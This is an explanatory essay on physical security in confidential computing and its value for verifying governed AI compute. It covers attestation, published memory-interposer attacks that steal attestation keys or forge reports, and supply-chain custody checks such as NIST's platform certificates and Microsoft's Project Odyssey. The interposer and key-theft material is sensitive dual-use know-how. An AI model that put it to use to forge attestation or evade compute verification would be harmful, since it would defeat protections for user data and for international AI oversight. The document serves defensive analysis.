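# Physical tamper evidence in hyperscale confidential computing: what cloud providers do, and what it is worth for governed AI compute

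## Why confidential computing depends on physical control of the server

Confidential computing runs a workload in hardware-isolated, usually encrypted memory, so that the operator of the machine cannot read or change it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit across a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever administers the server can then read it. Cloud providers offer confidential computing to customers who want to rent machines without exposing medical records, private messages or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make up the model) to the machines' owner.

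Such a workload runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing data in use, altering that data, or altering the code. Intel's SGX, an early design, protects part of a single program, and developers had to restructure their software to use it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, so existing software can run unchanged. Nvidia has added comparable protections to the graphics processors, or GPUs, that run AI models.

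Confidential computing protects mainly against hostile software. Processor makers largely rely on the data center's locks, guards and records to protect against someone who could open the server's case and attach equipment to its circuits. Tamper evidence, meaning any measure that makes physical interference detectable afterwards, is part of this physical security. Its value depends on who is interfering and who checks for traces.

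### One request to a confidential server

Suppose a WhatsApp user asks the app to summarize some unread messages. The phone cannot run a large enough model, so it has to send them to a server, and Meta's stated aim is that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read them there. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last revised in October 2026, describes the process. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential and connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. A load balancer then picks a server without access to the user's identity.

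Before the phone sends any message text, it sends a nonce, a random number used only once. Software inside the TEE generates a new public and private key pair and requests an attestation report from a security processor built into the server's AMD chip. The report contains measurements of the software that the machine loaded at startup. These are cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software. The report also covers the chip's firmware versions, the new public key and the nonce. The security processor signs the report with a key specific to that chip.

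The phone then checks the report. It follows the signature from the chip's key through an intermediate AMD certificate to AMD's root key, a copy of which Meta builds into the app. It confirms that the nonce is its own, which rules out a replay of an old report, and that the public key in the report matches the one on the connection. It also requires proof that the measurements appear in Cloudflare's log, so that Meta cannot quietly run code it has not registered. It rejects firmware older than a set minimum. The phone encrypts and sends the messages only if every check passes, using a key that it shares only with the TEE.

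This procedure is called remote attestation. Hardware signs a statement that identifies the device and the software running on it to a distant party. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines general terms for the roles involved. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing data. One machine can hold several roles. The phone in the WhatsApp exchange, for example, is both verifier and relying party.

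### Root of trust and memory encryption

Each of the phone's checks on the server depends on the AMD chip. A root of trust is a component whose keys and behavior the other security checks rely on. In AMD's design, the root of trust is a security processor holding a unique secret that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. The processor derives its signing key from this secret and its firmware version numbers, so a chip running old firmware cannot sign as though it had the new version.

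From there trust extends upward in layers. The security processor hashes the first software to load, that software checks the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the application. The virtual machine also checks any attached Nvidia GPU against reference measurements from Nvidia. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same layering in general terms and note that claims about the bottom layer typically come from an outside endorser. For the WhatsApp server that endorser is AMD. The phone can only test whether the signer has a secret key that AMD says belongs to a genuine chip, so anyone who extracts that key can sign equally convincing reports for a machine with no protection.

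Memory encryption covers a different weakness. A server's main memory sits on modules separate from the processor, so data moving between them crosses the circuit board's wiring. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, the hardware decrypts data as it arrives from memory, the workload operates on it inside the TEE, and the hardware encrypts the result on its way back out. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key and keeps those keys away from the host's software. It also mixes each block's physical address into the encryption, so a block won't decrypt correctly if an attacker moves it elsewhere in memory.

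Encryption does not cover some of the hardware used for AI. The memory attached to Nvidia's H100 GPU is not encrypted, and neither are the NVLink connections between H100s. Meta acknowledges both gaps. For the memory, it relies partly on the speed of the interface and on the way the chip's packaging encloses the connections. For NVLink, it relies on speed and on the fact that nobody currently sells equipment to tap it. These are reasonable grounds for thinking an attack would be difficult, but they depend on physical difficulty and the market for laboratory tools rather than encryption. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including the compute cores, and not only around the root of trust.

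### What attestation leaves out

Two servers with the same processor model, firmware and software can both produce valid attestation reports, even if one is in a guarded data hall and the other is on a workbench in an attacker's garage. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) explains that a report certifies the processor model, the revision of its internal code and the state of the software at launch, but provides no evidence of where the processor is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) makes the same observation about Intel's and AMD's reports. A standard report also doesn't show who has a key to the room or whether somebody has opened the case.

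*TEE Anchor* (2026) bases its threat model on this gap. Its attacker physically controls one machine and passes it off as a trusted organization's. Attestation reports do generally contain or lead to an identifier unique to the processor, and some providers and researchers have begun linking these identifiers to known data centers. Without such a registry, a verifier can't tell from the identifier where the processor is.

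Sources disagree about which physical attacks a TEE should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the outsiders a TEE may have to exclude. It puts the simpler physical attacks in scope, including removing memory modules to read their contents, monitoring the wiring between components, and plugging an attack device into a port. It leaves out only long or invasive work, such as scraping a chip open or probing it under an electron microscope. ANSSI notes that processor makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organization, excludes probing and glitching (disturbing a chip's power or timing to cause errors) on the ground that the cloud provider's own physical security deals with them. Interposer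 attacks, in which a small device between a memory module and its slot reads the traffic, therefore fall within the consortium's scope but outside the processor makers' security targets.

Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model was a design choice. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been toward TEEs with very low overhead, even if that means giving up resistance to physical attack, so a customer has to judge the machine's surroundings separately from its attestation. In commercial confidential computing, the chip maker supplies the isolation and the cloud operator supplies the physical protection. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, call this a misalignment, because a customer who wants protection from the provider still depends on the provider for physical protection,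 and the attestation report doesn't confirm which provider that is.

ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their cloud provider to choose a different provider or use their own hardware on their own premises. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the cloud system behind Apple Intelligence, addresses more of the problem than most. Its threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the server, and its defenses start with imaging the hardware at the factory. Since 2026, some of the system's work has run in Google's data centers, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, so Apple no longer always controls the building that houses the servers.

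### Tamper evidence over a server's life

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure as tamper-evident if it is hard to interfere with the enclosure without leaving traces that an inspector would easily notice and an attacker could not easily hide. Tamper resistance makes interference difficult, for example by burying sensitive wiring inside a chip package. Tamper response acts when a sensor detects interference, for example by erasing the keys.

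A single product can combine tamper resistance, tamper response and tamper evidence, but each fails differently. Resistance fails when an attacker has enough skill and time. Response can fail when the sensor loses power, which is one reason *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* looks for alternatives to designs that need a battery. Evidence fails when nobody examines it, or when the examiner has a reason not to report tampering.

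People can touch a server at six stages, and the hands are different at each:

- Manufacture. A foundry makes the processor, the vendor creates or installs its keys, and a factory assembles the board. The Confidential Computing Consortium places attacks on the processor at this stage, including attacks on the creation of its keys, outside the scope of confidential computing.
- Shipping. The machine passes through trucks, warehouses and customs while switched off, so no software on it can report anything.
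- Installation. Data center staff unpack the server, put it in a rack and connect it. This is the natural moment to compare what arrived with what the factory built.
- Operation. The server holds customers' data, often for years, within reach of anyone admitted to the hall.
- Repair. A technician opens the case for a good reason and may swap parts, so an opened case proves little unless somebody can match it to a work order.
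- Disposal. The server leaves the building, possibly with a working processor whose keys can still sign.

Much of the research on attestation leaves the first and last stages on this list out of scope. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that nobody has compromised the machine before it reaches the trusted provider, and that the sensitive keys are gone once it leaves. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach worry more about machines leaving. A provider or an insider could carry an endorsed machine out of the data center, and until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory, the machine would keep producing valid proofs that it was still there.

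### Three adversaries

A rogue technician works for the provider or one of its contractors and acts against the employer's wishes. The technician has a badge and a reason to be in the building, but usually little time alone with any one server. Meta lists malicious or compromised insiders first among its threat actors. ANSSI separates the administrator, who attacks through software, from the person who can reach the hardware, because commercial TEEs are designed to stop administrators but are not claimed to stop people with physical access. The provider has every reason to collect good evidence of tampering by a rogue technician and to act on it.

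A foreign state attacking an honest provider has more money and patience, and it can work far from the data center. It might recruit the technician, intercept a shipment or pressure a supplier. ANSSI's category of supply-chain attackers includes those with "a very high power to coerce suppliers", who could obtain a processor's private keys without visiting the server. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that its members' technology aims to make attacks economically or logically unviable, but concedes that states and some academic institutions may judge differently whether an attack is worthwhile. The provider still shares the customer's interest in investigating any trace of tampering it finds.

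That common interest disappears when the provider or host government wants to deceive an outside verifier. This adversary controls the building, the staff, the cameras and the maintenance records, and it can spend months taking a server apart undisturbed. MITRE's draft considers a provider whose verification service is "compromised, coerced, or adversarial" and signs valid-looking statements for the wrong machine. Its remedy is to accept only evidence rooted in the silicon. Yet the same draft assumes that the provider's physical security keeps the silicon safe, so the verifier no longer relies on the provider's signature but still relies on the provider not to tamper with the hardware. ANSSI's advice to go elsewhere does not help either, because the verifier has to check this particular provider.

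That last adversary matters most for governed AI compute, meaning AI hardware whose use is limited by a law, license or international agreement. The hardware's holder (the prover) must show that it complies, and another party (the verifier) checks.

Suppose two countries agree to cap the size of AI training runs and declare their large data centers to each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how visiting inspectors could count the chips, match each one's unique identifier to a list, check that nobody has modified the chips, and audit the site's security. They could also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw, to detect undeclared chips. According to the paper, checking for modification should be easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. If the agreement also required the chips to attest to the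 jobs they run, the inspectors would need the server to report accurately on its operator, whereas the WhatsApp user needed it to keep a secret from its operator. A government that planned to exceed the cap would have a motive to extract a signing key and forge the reports.

Perfect resistance to a state with unlimited access to its own machines is probably out of reach, and verification proposals mostly aim lower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that verifiers could put their own monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures and routinely inspect a random sample. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes its standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under that standard, if a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that can be found later. The paper adds that editing or probing thousands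 of chips one by one is economically implausible even for very capable actors. This argument is persuasive for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but weaker where one stolen key can sign for other machines, unless the verifier also notices more work reported under a single chip identifier than one chip could do.

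## Physical attacks that remote attestation does not reveal

In September and October 2025, two university teams showed that someone with access to a server's memory slots could defeat confidential computing cheaply. One team came mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, the other from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both built interposers, small boards that sit between a memory module and its slot. An attestation report can look the same whether or not an interposer is present.

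Projects that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built their own setup for under $1,000, partly from second-hand parts.

### Three attacks on server memory

WireTap, from the American team, is passive. Its interposer copies encrypted traffic without changing it, and the researchers used the copies to work out the key an Intel server uses to sign SGX attestations. Battering RAM, from the European team, is active. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so software the attacker controls can reach a protected program's data. According to the WireTap team, as reported by The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity.

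Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory. A month later the American team announced TEE.fail, which extended WireTap's method to the DDR5 memory in current servers and to the newer designs that protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Hardware tested | Equipment cost | Physical access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX (third-generation Xeon), DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
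| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX (fifth-generation Xeon), AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 5), DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Theft of an Intel certification key, and of a workload's signing keys on AMD |

KU Leuven published the cost of Battering RAM, and the times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company. A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail, perhaps because it counts fewer steps. According to the same report, the attacker must also compromise the core of the server's operating system. This would not stop a dishonest provider, which already runs the operating system, but a rogue technician would need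 administrator rights or an accomplice.

More processors are vulnerable than were tested. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as vulnerable.

### Why the ciphertext repeats

The attacks exploit the same weakness in how servers encrypt memory. The server computes the ciphertext it sends to the memory module as C = E(K, A, P), where K is the key, A the physical address and P the data. Because nothing else enters the calculation, writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, as long as the key hasn't changed. Only a different address makes the same data encrypt differently under that key. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption, and *TEE Anchor* identifies it as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

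An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can recognize it when it recurs. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address, someone who learns which ciphertext stands for "yes" can read every later answer without the key. Intel (2025) describes WireTap as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data with few possible values. Signing software handles many such values, and each one an attacker recognizes reveals part of the signing key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by observing a single signing operation.

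An active attacker can also replace current memory contents with an old ciphertext. The encryption includes no counter or date, so the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly at its address, and the processor cannot detect that the data is out of date.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this problem, because it changed one of the encryption inputs on every write. The processor then had to track a current value for every block of memory, which becomes burdensome when the protected area is large. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this feature to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) lists two thorough remedies: stronger cryptography, which Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned, and memory built closely into the processor, which limits its size and makes it hard to upgrade. Intel has told the TEE.fail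 team that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through an update. The servers now in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners retire them.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

Stealing a server's attestation key is worse than reading one workload's memory, because the thief can then impersonate the server to anyone who trusts it.

On Intel's processors, a protected program holds a certification key that Intel has vouched for and uses it to approve the keys that sign individual SGX and TDX reports. *TEE.fail* extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date and used it to approve a new signing key. Anyone with the new key could forge a report describing any software and sign it on any computer, even one without a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of the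 forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel could revoke the stolen key only after somebody discovered the theft.

An attack does more damage where many machines share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain system that promises private transactions, protects them with one master key and keeps a copy in a TEE on every participating server. WireTap used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. TEE.fail instead obtained the master key using data read directly from one server's protected memory, which better protection for attestation keys alone would not have prevented.

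TEE.fail had a narrower result on AMD's newest processors. It extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine. The attack worked despite a recent AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, because that feature does not stop an attacker from reading ciphertext off the memory bus.

Nvidia's GPUs were vulnerable through the CPU beside them. A GPU signs its own attestation, but the customer relies on the protected virtual machine on the CPU to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running an AI chat service without any TEE protection. The packaging that shields an H100's memory made no difference because the attack did not require breaking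 the GPU.

### The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop such attacks, and it pointed to a 2021 paper that set out the limits. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and kept to that position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD treats software attacks differently, and assigned a CVE to *SKYFALL*, a 2026 attack in which privileged software recovers a protected virtual machine's data from inside the processor.

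*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, gives the best defense of excluding physical attacks. Under AMD's model, the customer trusts the cloud provider as the guardian of the hardware but not as the operator of the software. The primer argues that the interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" the exclusion, since they show what happens when nobody guards the hardware. Even with this exclusion, the customer no longer has to trust a large body of software or the administrators who control it remotely.

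Large providers also guard their hardware well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. It calls an interposer attack "loud" because several people would have to know about it, and any of them might leave traces or report it. A secret legal order to the provider would be less likely to be discovered.

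The exclusion conflicts with how people describe and use the products. KU Leuven's announcement describes them as designed to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself", and many customers have believed that promise. Chuang and colleagues found TEEs in blockchain networks that anyone can join with a server kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. One of the systems they examined, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars a month on Intel TDX. Its users wanted protection from the operator, who has physical access to the server. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, blames such mistakes on a lack of clear messaging.

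The roles that AMD's model separates are also harder to separate inside a company. An employee who administers servers may be able to visit them, or may know someone who can. The argument that the customer trusts the physical host holds only if the customer knows who the host is, which a standard attestation report does not establish. In its notice, Intel advises customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", and suggests that owners could show which machines they control. Registries of processors in known data centers are one attempt to do so. Excluding physical attacks is fair as a specification of what the chips can do, and both companies had published the exclusion before the attacks. But customers still have to judge whether the physical host can be trusted, which attestation had seemed to make unnecessary.

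### Newer attacks and partial fixes

Chipmakers have fixed some of the earlier vulnerabilities. BadRAM, a 2024 attack that cost about $10, also made two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD responded by adding a startup check for duplicate addresses, which Intel's server designs already had. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM then got past this check because the check tests how memory behaves only at startup. To counter Battering RAM, Intel recommended cryptographic integrity, an optional setting on its newer Xeons that attaches a cryptographic check value to data in memory.

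That advice held as a general answer to active attacks for less than a year. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) presented a DDR5 interposer built from $159 worth of parts. The team included a Google researcher. The device drops chosen writes to memory without the processor detecting it, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. It works against Intel's TDX and server SGX, and AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers describe it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

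With TDX in its default mode, the researchers could read another customer's protected memory and then put everything back, leaving the victim running with its attestation unchanged. Cryptographic integrity blocked this attack but not a second one, in which they started their own virtual machine, containing whatever software they liked, and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report for the false measurement, without any key leaving the chip.

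Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD's Versal Gen 2 will have protection for the back of the chip built into the silicon. But Versal chips are reprogrammable devices, not the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines, and shielding a chip does not protect the wires between it and its memory.

Two other attacks discovered in 2026 needed no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious host software can interfere with AMD's security processor as it sets up memory protection, and then read protected virtual machines or forge their attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* shows how software can extract the secret seed from which an older generation of EPYC chips derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that seed could sign attestation reports as though the chip had newer firmware than it does.

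### What a defender could notice

While an interposer is installed, anyone who opens the case and knows what the memory slots should look like can see it. KU Leuven's warning that an attacker could use Battering RAM "without leaving any trace" may well be true of the server's software logs, or of the server once the interposer is removed, but it cannot be true of the interposer itself.

How long the board has to stay in the server depends on what the attacker wants. With WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker may need it only until they have stolen a key. They can then remove the board, put the original memory back and use the key elsewhere, and an inspector who arrives the following week will find an ordinary server. DDRop's forged reports come from the attacked machine, and the board has to be in place when the attacker sets up each rogue virtual machine. Regular inspection, by eye or by camera,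 is therefore much more likely to catch DDRop than a key thief who has already removed the board.

Catching someone who steals a key this way depends on noticing their visit to the server. A technician doing a repair can spend 15 or even 45 minutes at an open server without seeming unusual, and guards at the door would let that technician in. A sensor on the chassis could record the opening, and staff could compare the record with the day's work orders. Technicians normally have to switch a server off before they change its memory, so an unscheduled outage is another sign. The earlier DDR5 attack needed bulky instruments connected to the board, which cameras over the racks might show, and it slowed the memory down, which monitoring could detect. DDRop, from De Meulemeester and colleagues, removes both clues because it is compact and runs at the memory's full speed. It also takes only minutes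 to install.

They also list supply-chain tampering as a way to gain access. If someone fits an interposer or swaps in a modified memory module while the server is in transit, the data center's cameras won't record anything unusual, and staff would have to find the change by examining the board on arrival. The software attacks on AMD leave no evidence that any of these controls could detect.

A provider that discovers an unexplained opening therefore has to do more than look inside. If the case was open long enough for someone to copy a key, the machine's old attestation key is no longer safe to trust, even if an inspection finds an empty memory slot and a clean board.

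## Tracking hardware from factory to rack

To spot a foreign part in a server, an inspector must know which parts belong there. Cloud providers get that knowledge from the chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of hardware, where and when, from manufacture to disposal. Some of this record is ordinary logistics paperwork, and the rest is signed digital lists of keys and components that the recipient can compare with the machine.

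The table combines practices that several companies describe separately. The alarms for repair and disposal are inferred from the records kept at those steps, not taken from any company's published rules.

| Step | Record | Who signs | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Public key of each root-of-trust chip | Chip supplier or cloud provider | A chip turns up later with an identity missing from the list |
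| Assembly | Models and serial numbers of the server's parts | Server maker, or Intel on its behalf | The finished server fails a check against its own list |
| Shipment | Each handover and the state of the packaging | Carrier | Damage, missing tape or an unexplained gap |
| Receipt | Fresh inventory of the server's parts | Recipient, for the delivery | An invalid signature, or a missing or changed part |
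| Installation | Machine identity and firmware measurements | The server's root of trust | An unknown identity or unexpected firmware |
| Repair | Work order, old and new parts, updated list | Owner or server maker | A change with no matching work order |
| Disposal | Retirement of the machine's identity | Owner | A retired identity comes back into use |

### Keys and component lists

The digital part of the record starts with a key pair inside a chip. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design, generates its keys there and releases only the public halves. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, a Microsoft article, describes a system that collects these public keys at each stage of manufacturing. The system signs a certificate approving the device for Microsoft's Azure cloud only after checking the keys against the bill of materials and the manufacturing records. In Microsoft's *Project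 Cerberus*, another root-of-trust design, every chip has a unique identity that traces back to a Microsoft certificate authority. A counterfeiter who copies the number printed on such a chip still cannot produce its signatures.

A key provides no evidence of what happened to the silicon before the key existed. Intel's Assured Supply Chain program covers part of that period by recording each chip's progress through manufacturing. But Intel first offered it on laptop and desktop processors, not on the server processors used for confidential computing.

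When a factory assembles a server, it lists the parts in a manifest. A platform certificate is a signed version of this list, made at manufacture and checked on delivery. It also names a particular Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a unique key. This stops someone from presenting a clean server's certificate with a different server, because the second server's TPM does not have the right key.

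The manufacturer signs the original certificate, so relying on this evidence means trusting the manufacturer rather than the cloud provider. A factory that adds a malicious part before making the parts list can falsify the list, and a state that can compel the manufacturer to sign can obtain a false certificate.

### The NIST demonstration

The most detailed public trial of platform certificates comes from NIST, the American standards agency. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022; Special Publication 1800-34) describes a prototype built first for laptops and then for servers. The prototype covers a manufacturer creating the signed record, a buyer checking a machine that arrived through a channel the buyer cannot verify, and the buyer continuing to check the machine in use. The team left out protections that a customer cannot check electronically,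 such as packaging seals and visual inspection of the board.

After Dell's server was assembled, the factory collected its component data. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the board that manages the machine independently of the main processor, created a key pair, and Dell's manufacturing authority signed a certificate containing the component list. The buyer runs a program called Secured Component Verification, which needs no network connection. It checks that the certificate traces back to Dell's root authority, then sends the BMC a challenge that can be answered only with the matching private key. If either check fails, the program reports a failure without checking the components. Otherwise, it takes a new inventory, compares it with the factory's, and logs the expected and detected components.

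HPE's open-source Platform Certificate Verification Tool makes a similar comparison and can also run offline. It relies on keys held in the TPM, including one that permanently identifies the server. The certificate on the test server came from an HPE demonstration authority.

Intel's Transparent Supply Chain adds a second company to the process. As Intel describes it, a computer maker collects the data with Intel's tools and sends it to Intel, which signs it and puts it on a web portal. In the demonstration, the buyer entered the machine's serial number, downloaded the files and compared them with a scan of the delivered machine's parts, including the motherboard, processor, memory modules, drives and power supplies. Someone at the factory who wanted to change the list afterwards would have to change Intel's signed copy too. But Intel signs what the factory sends without examining the machine,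 so its signature doesn't show that the list was accurate to begin with.

The team recommends running these tests on a quarantine network, before the new machine can reach anything important. The prototype added each machine that passed to an asset database, with a unique identifier and a list of its components. A separate scanner recorded the firmware so that staff could see later changes.

The tools accepted the genuine machines and caught simple mismatches. Validation with Intel's software failed when the team supplied the component file for a different computer or the wrong platform certificate. In another test, the monitoring system detected a component swap after the researchers changed a virtual machine's hardware. These tests show that the comparison works, but none of them used a part designed to look genuine. Diamond and colleagues say their analysis was not a red-team exercise,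 in which specialists imitate an attacker. Some of the software was also experimental, including a certificate checker from the National Security Agency that was unsuitable for production use.

### Seals, carriers and signatures

Only people and packaging can protect a server in transit. Oracle, which runs a cloud and sells servers, publishes its shipping practice. Oracle and its carriers keep custody from pickup until the agreed point of delivery, usually the customer's signature or arrival at a designated airport. The carrier documents each leg. At each transfer point, someone checks the freight for damage or tampering and notes any exception in the shipping papers or the carrier's system. If delivery ends with the customer's signature, the customer must inspect the shipment before signing, for example for missing tape or bands.

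The handover checks can narrow down when something went wrong. If a crate is intact at one warehouse but has a broken band at the next, investigators know which leg of the journey to examine. They can also hold the server for closer inspection, even if its component list still matches.

This protects well against theft and careless tampering, but a patient attacker can open a crate, alter the server and replace the tape and bands. An intelligence agency that intercepts a shipment would have little trouble doing so. Uniquely numbered seals are harder to replace convincingly, provided the sender transmits the numbers separately and the recipient checks them. Oracle doesn't mention such numbers in its description. Under its airport option, the customer is also responsible for transport from the airport to the building.

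The signature rule applies to deliveries to customers. For hardware it buys for its own cloud, Oracle says it instead evaluates each supplier's finances, integrity and security practices, and has its own ethical hackers look for weaknesses in products it is considering. These measures reduce the chance of buying from a bad supplier but would not reveal tampering with a particular crate.

### Three changes to one server

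Suppose a server leaves the factory with a valid platform certificate, and someone opens its crate on the way to the data center. When it arrives, a technician runs the verification program. The intruder has not touched the BMC or the TPM, so the program accepts the certificate and the machine's identity, then checks the parts.

If the manifest lists a drive with serial number 1001 but the drive in that bay reports 2002, the program flags a mismatch. The technician cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the drive is malicious or the factory made a late substitution and forgot to update the list, so the server should stay in quarantine until the supplier explains the difference.

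This time the intruder programs the replacement drive to report the original drive's serial number, 1001. Comparing serial numbers does not detect the swap, because the drive reports its own number.

The Seagate drives in the NIST demonstration would have exposed this trick, because each holds a private key. The program reads the drive's certificate, checks that it leads back to Seagate, and sends the drive a timestamp to sign. A cloned drive can present a copy of the certificate but cannot produce the signature. The program can also request a signed report of the drive's firmware, in case an intruder has kept the genuine drive and changed its code. The buyer needs a trusted list of correct firmware values to interpret that report, and the NIST team received these values directly for the demonstration. A cloned serial number will pass if the drive or memory module has no key.

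The intruder now leaves every original component in place and fits a passive interposer to one of the memory slots. The interposer has no serial number or key and does not respond when the program takes its inventory. The memory module behind it still reports the correct serial number, and the drives and the BMC still answer their challenges. The server passes because every entry on the manifest matches.

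Giving every listed part its own key would not help, because the listed parts are all genuine. The program can detect that an expected part is missing or different, and it may detect an extra part that identifies itself, such as a second network card. It cannot detect an interposer of this kind, which does not identify itself and leaves the listed parts unchanged. Someone has to inspect the board by eye, with a camera or with X-rays.

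### Microsoft's Project Odyssey

A buyer can check one new server against one certificate, but Azure has millions of servers and adds thousands more every day, according to Microsoft, so it needs a common record of which devices are genuine. Microsoft (2023) announced Project Odyssey as a way to verify the origin of each server's root-of-trust chips from the factory to daily use.

Suppliers upload signed manifests of these chips' identities to a database. Microsoft and its suppliers can verify the identities again as workers build the chips into components, the components into server blades, and the blades into racks. The racks go through more checks when they reach the data center. Before a server can host customers' workloads, it has to attest, and Microsoft can compare its identity with the database again. Microsoft expects servers to repeat this attestation periodically, so that staff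 can detect whether someone has replaced a blade or motherboard without authorization and remove the machine.

Anyone who can add entries to the database could make a rogue device look approved. Microsoft therefore connects the database to Azure Confidential Ledger, a record that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. If an administrator alters an identity in the database, a check against the ledger should expose the difference. The ledger does not protect against an entry that was false when the supplier submitted it.

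This arrangement is also somewhat circular, because Odyssey relies on confidential computing to protect the records that help establish whether confidential-computing hardware is genuine. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) explains that the software underneath the ledger uses TEEs to protect its code and data. That software also replicates its data across machines and keeps an auditable history, which could help reveal a change, but only to someone with access to that history.

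Parts of Odyssey are clearly in production, including the ledger and Microsoft's verification of every host before it joins the Azure fleet. In Microsoft's announcement, a Lenovo executive says Lenovo has implemented the process in its component and system-integration factories and adds its own identifying data.

The status of the complete system is less clear. The 2023 announcement describes what Odyssey "aims to" do and what servers are "expected to" undergo. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, written later, describes an apparent successor, Hardware Key Management Services, in the present tense. That system uses the same ledger as Odyssey and follows devices from chip manufacturing to decommissioning. But it depends on a chip design called Caliptra, and according to the article, suppliers were not expected to start delivering products with Caliptra until the following year.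 Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*, an overview from 2025, still describes verifying every component in the supply chain as an aim. Neither that overview nor the summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) mentions Odyssey.

Microsoft probably runs much of the process under other names, but it has not confirmed that the process covers the whole fleet. None of these accounts gives the share of servers covered or the number of mismatches found, or describes a way for customers to look up the history of the server that runs their workload. For an outsider, Odyssey is evidence that such tracking is practical at a large scale, but not evidence about any particular machine.

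### Repairs, spare parts and disposal

The factory's list goes out of date the first time a technician replaces a part. From then on, every comparison shows a mismatch, whether the new part is an approved spare or a compromised one. Microsoft says thousands of Azure hosts undergo maintenance every day, including reboots and software refreshes. If even a small share of these hosts receive new parts, staff would soon learn to ignore the mismatches unless somebody kept the lists up to date.

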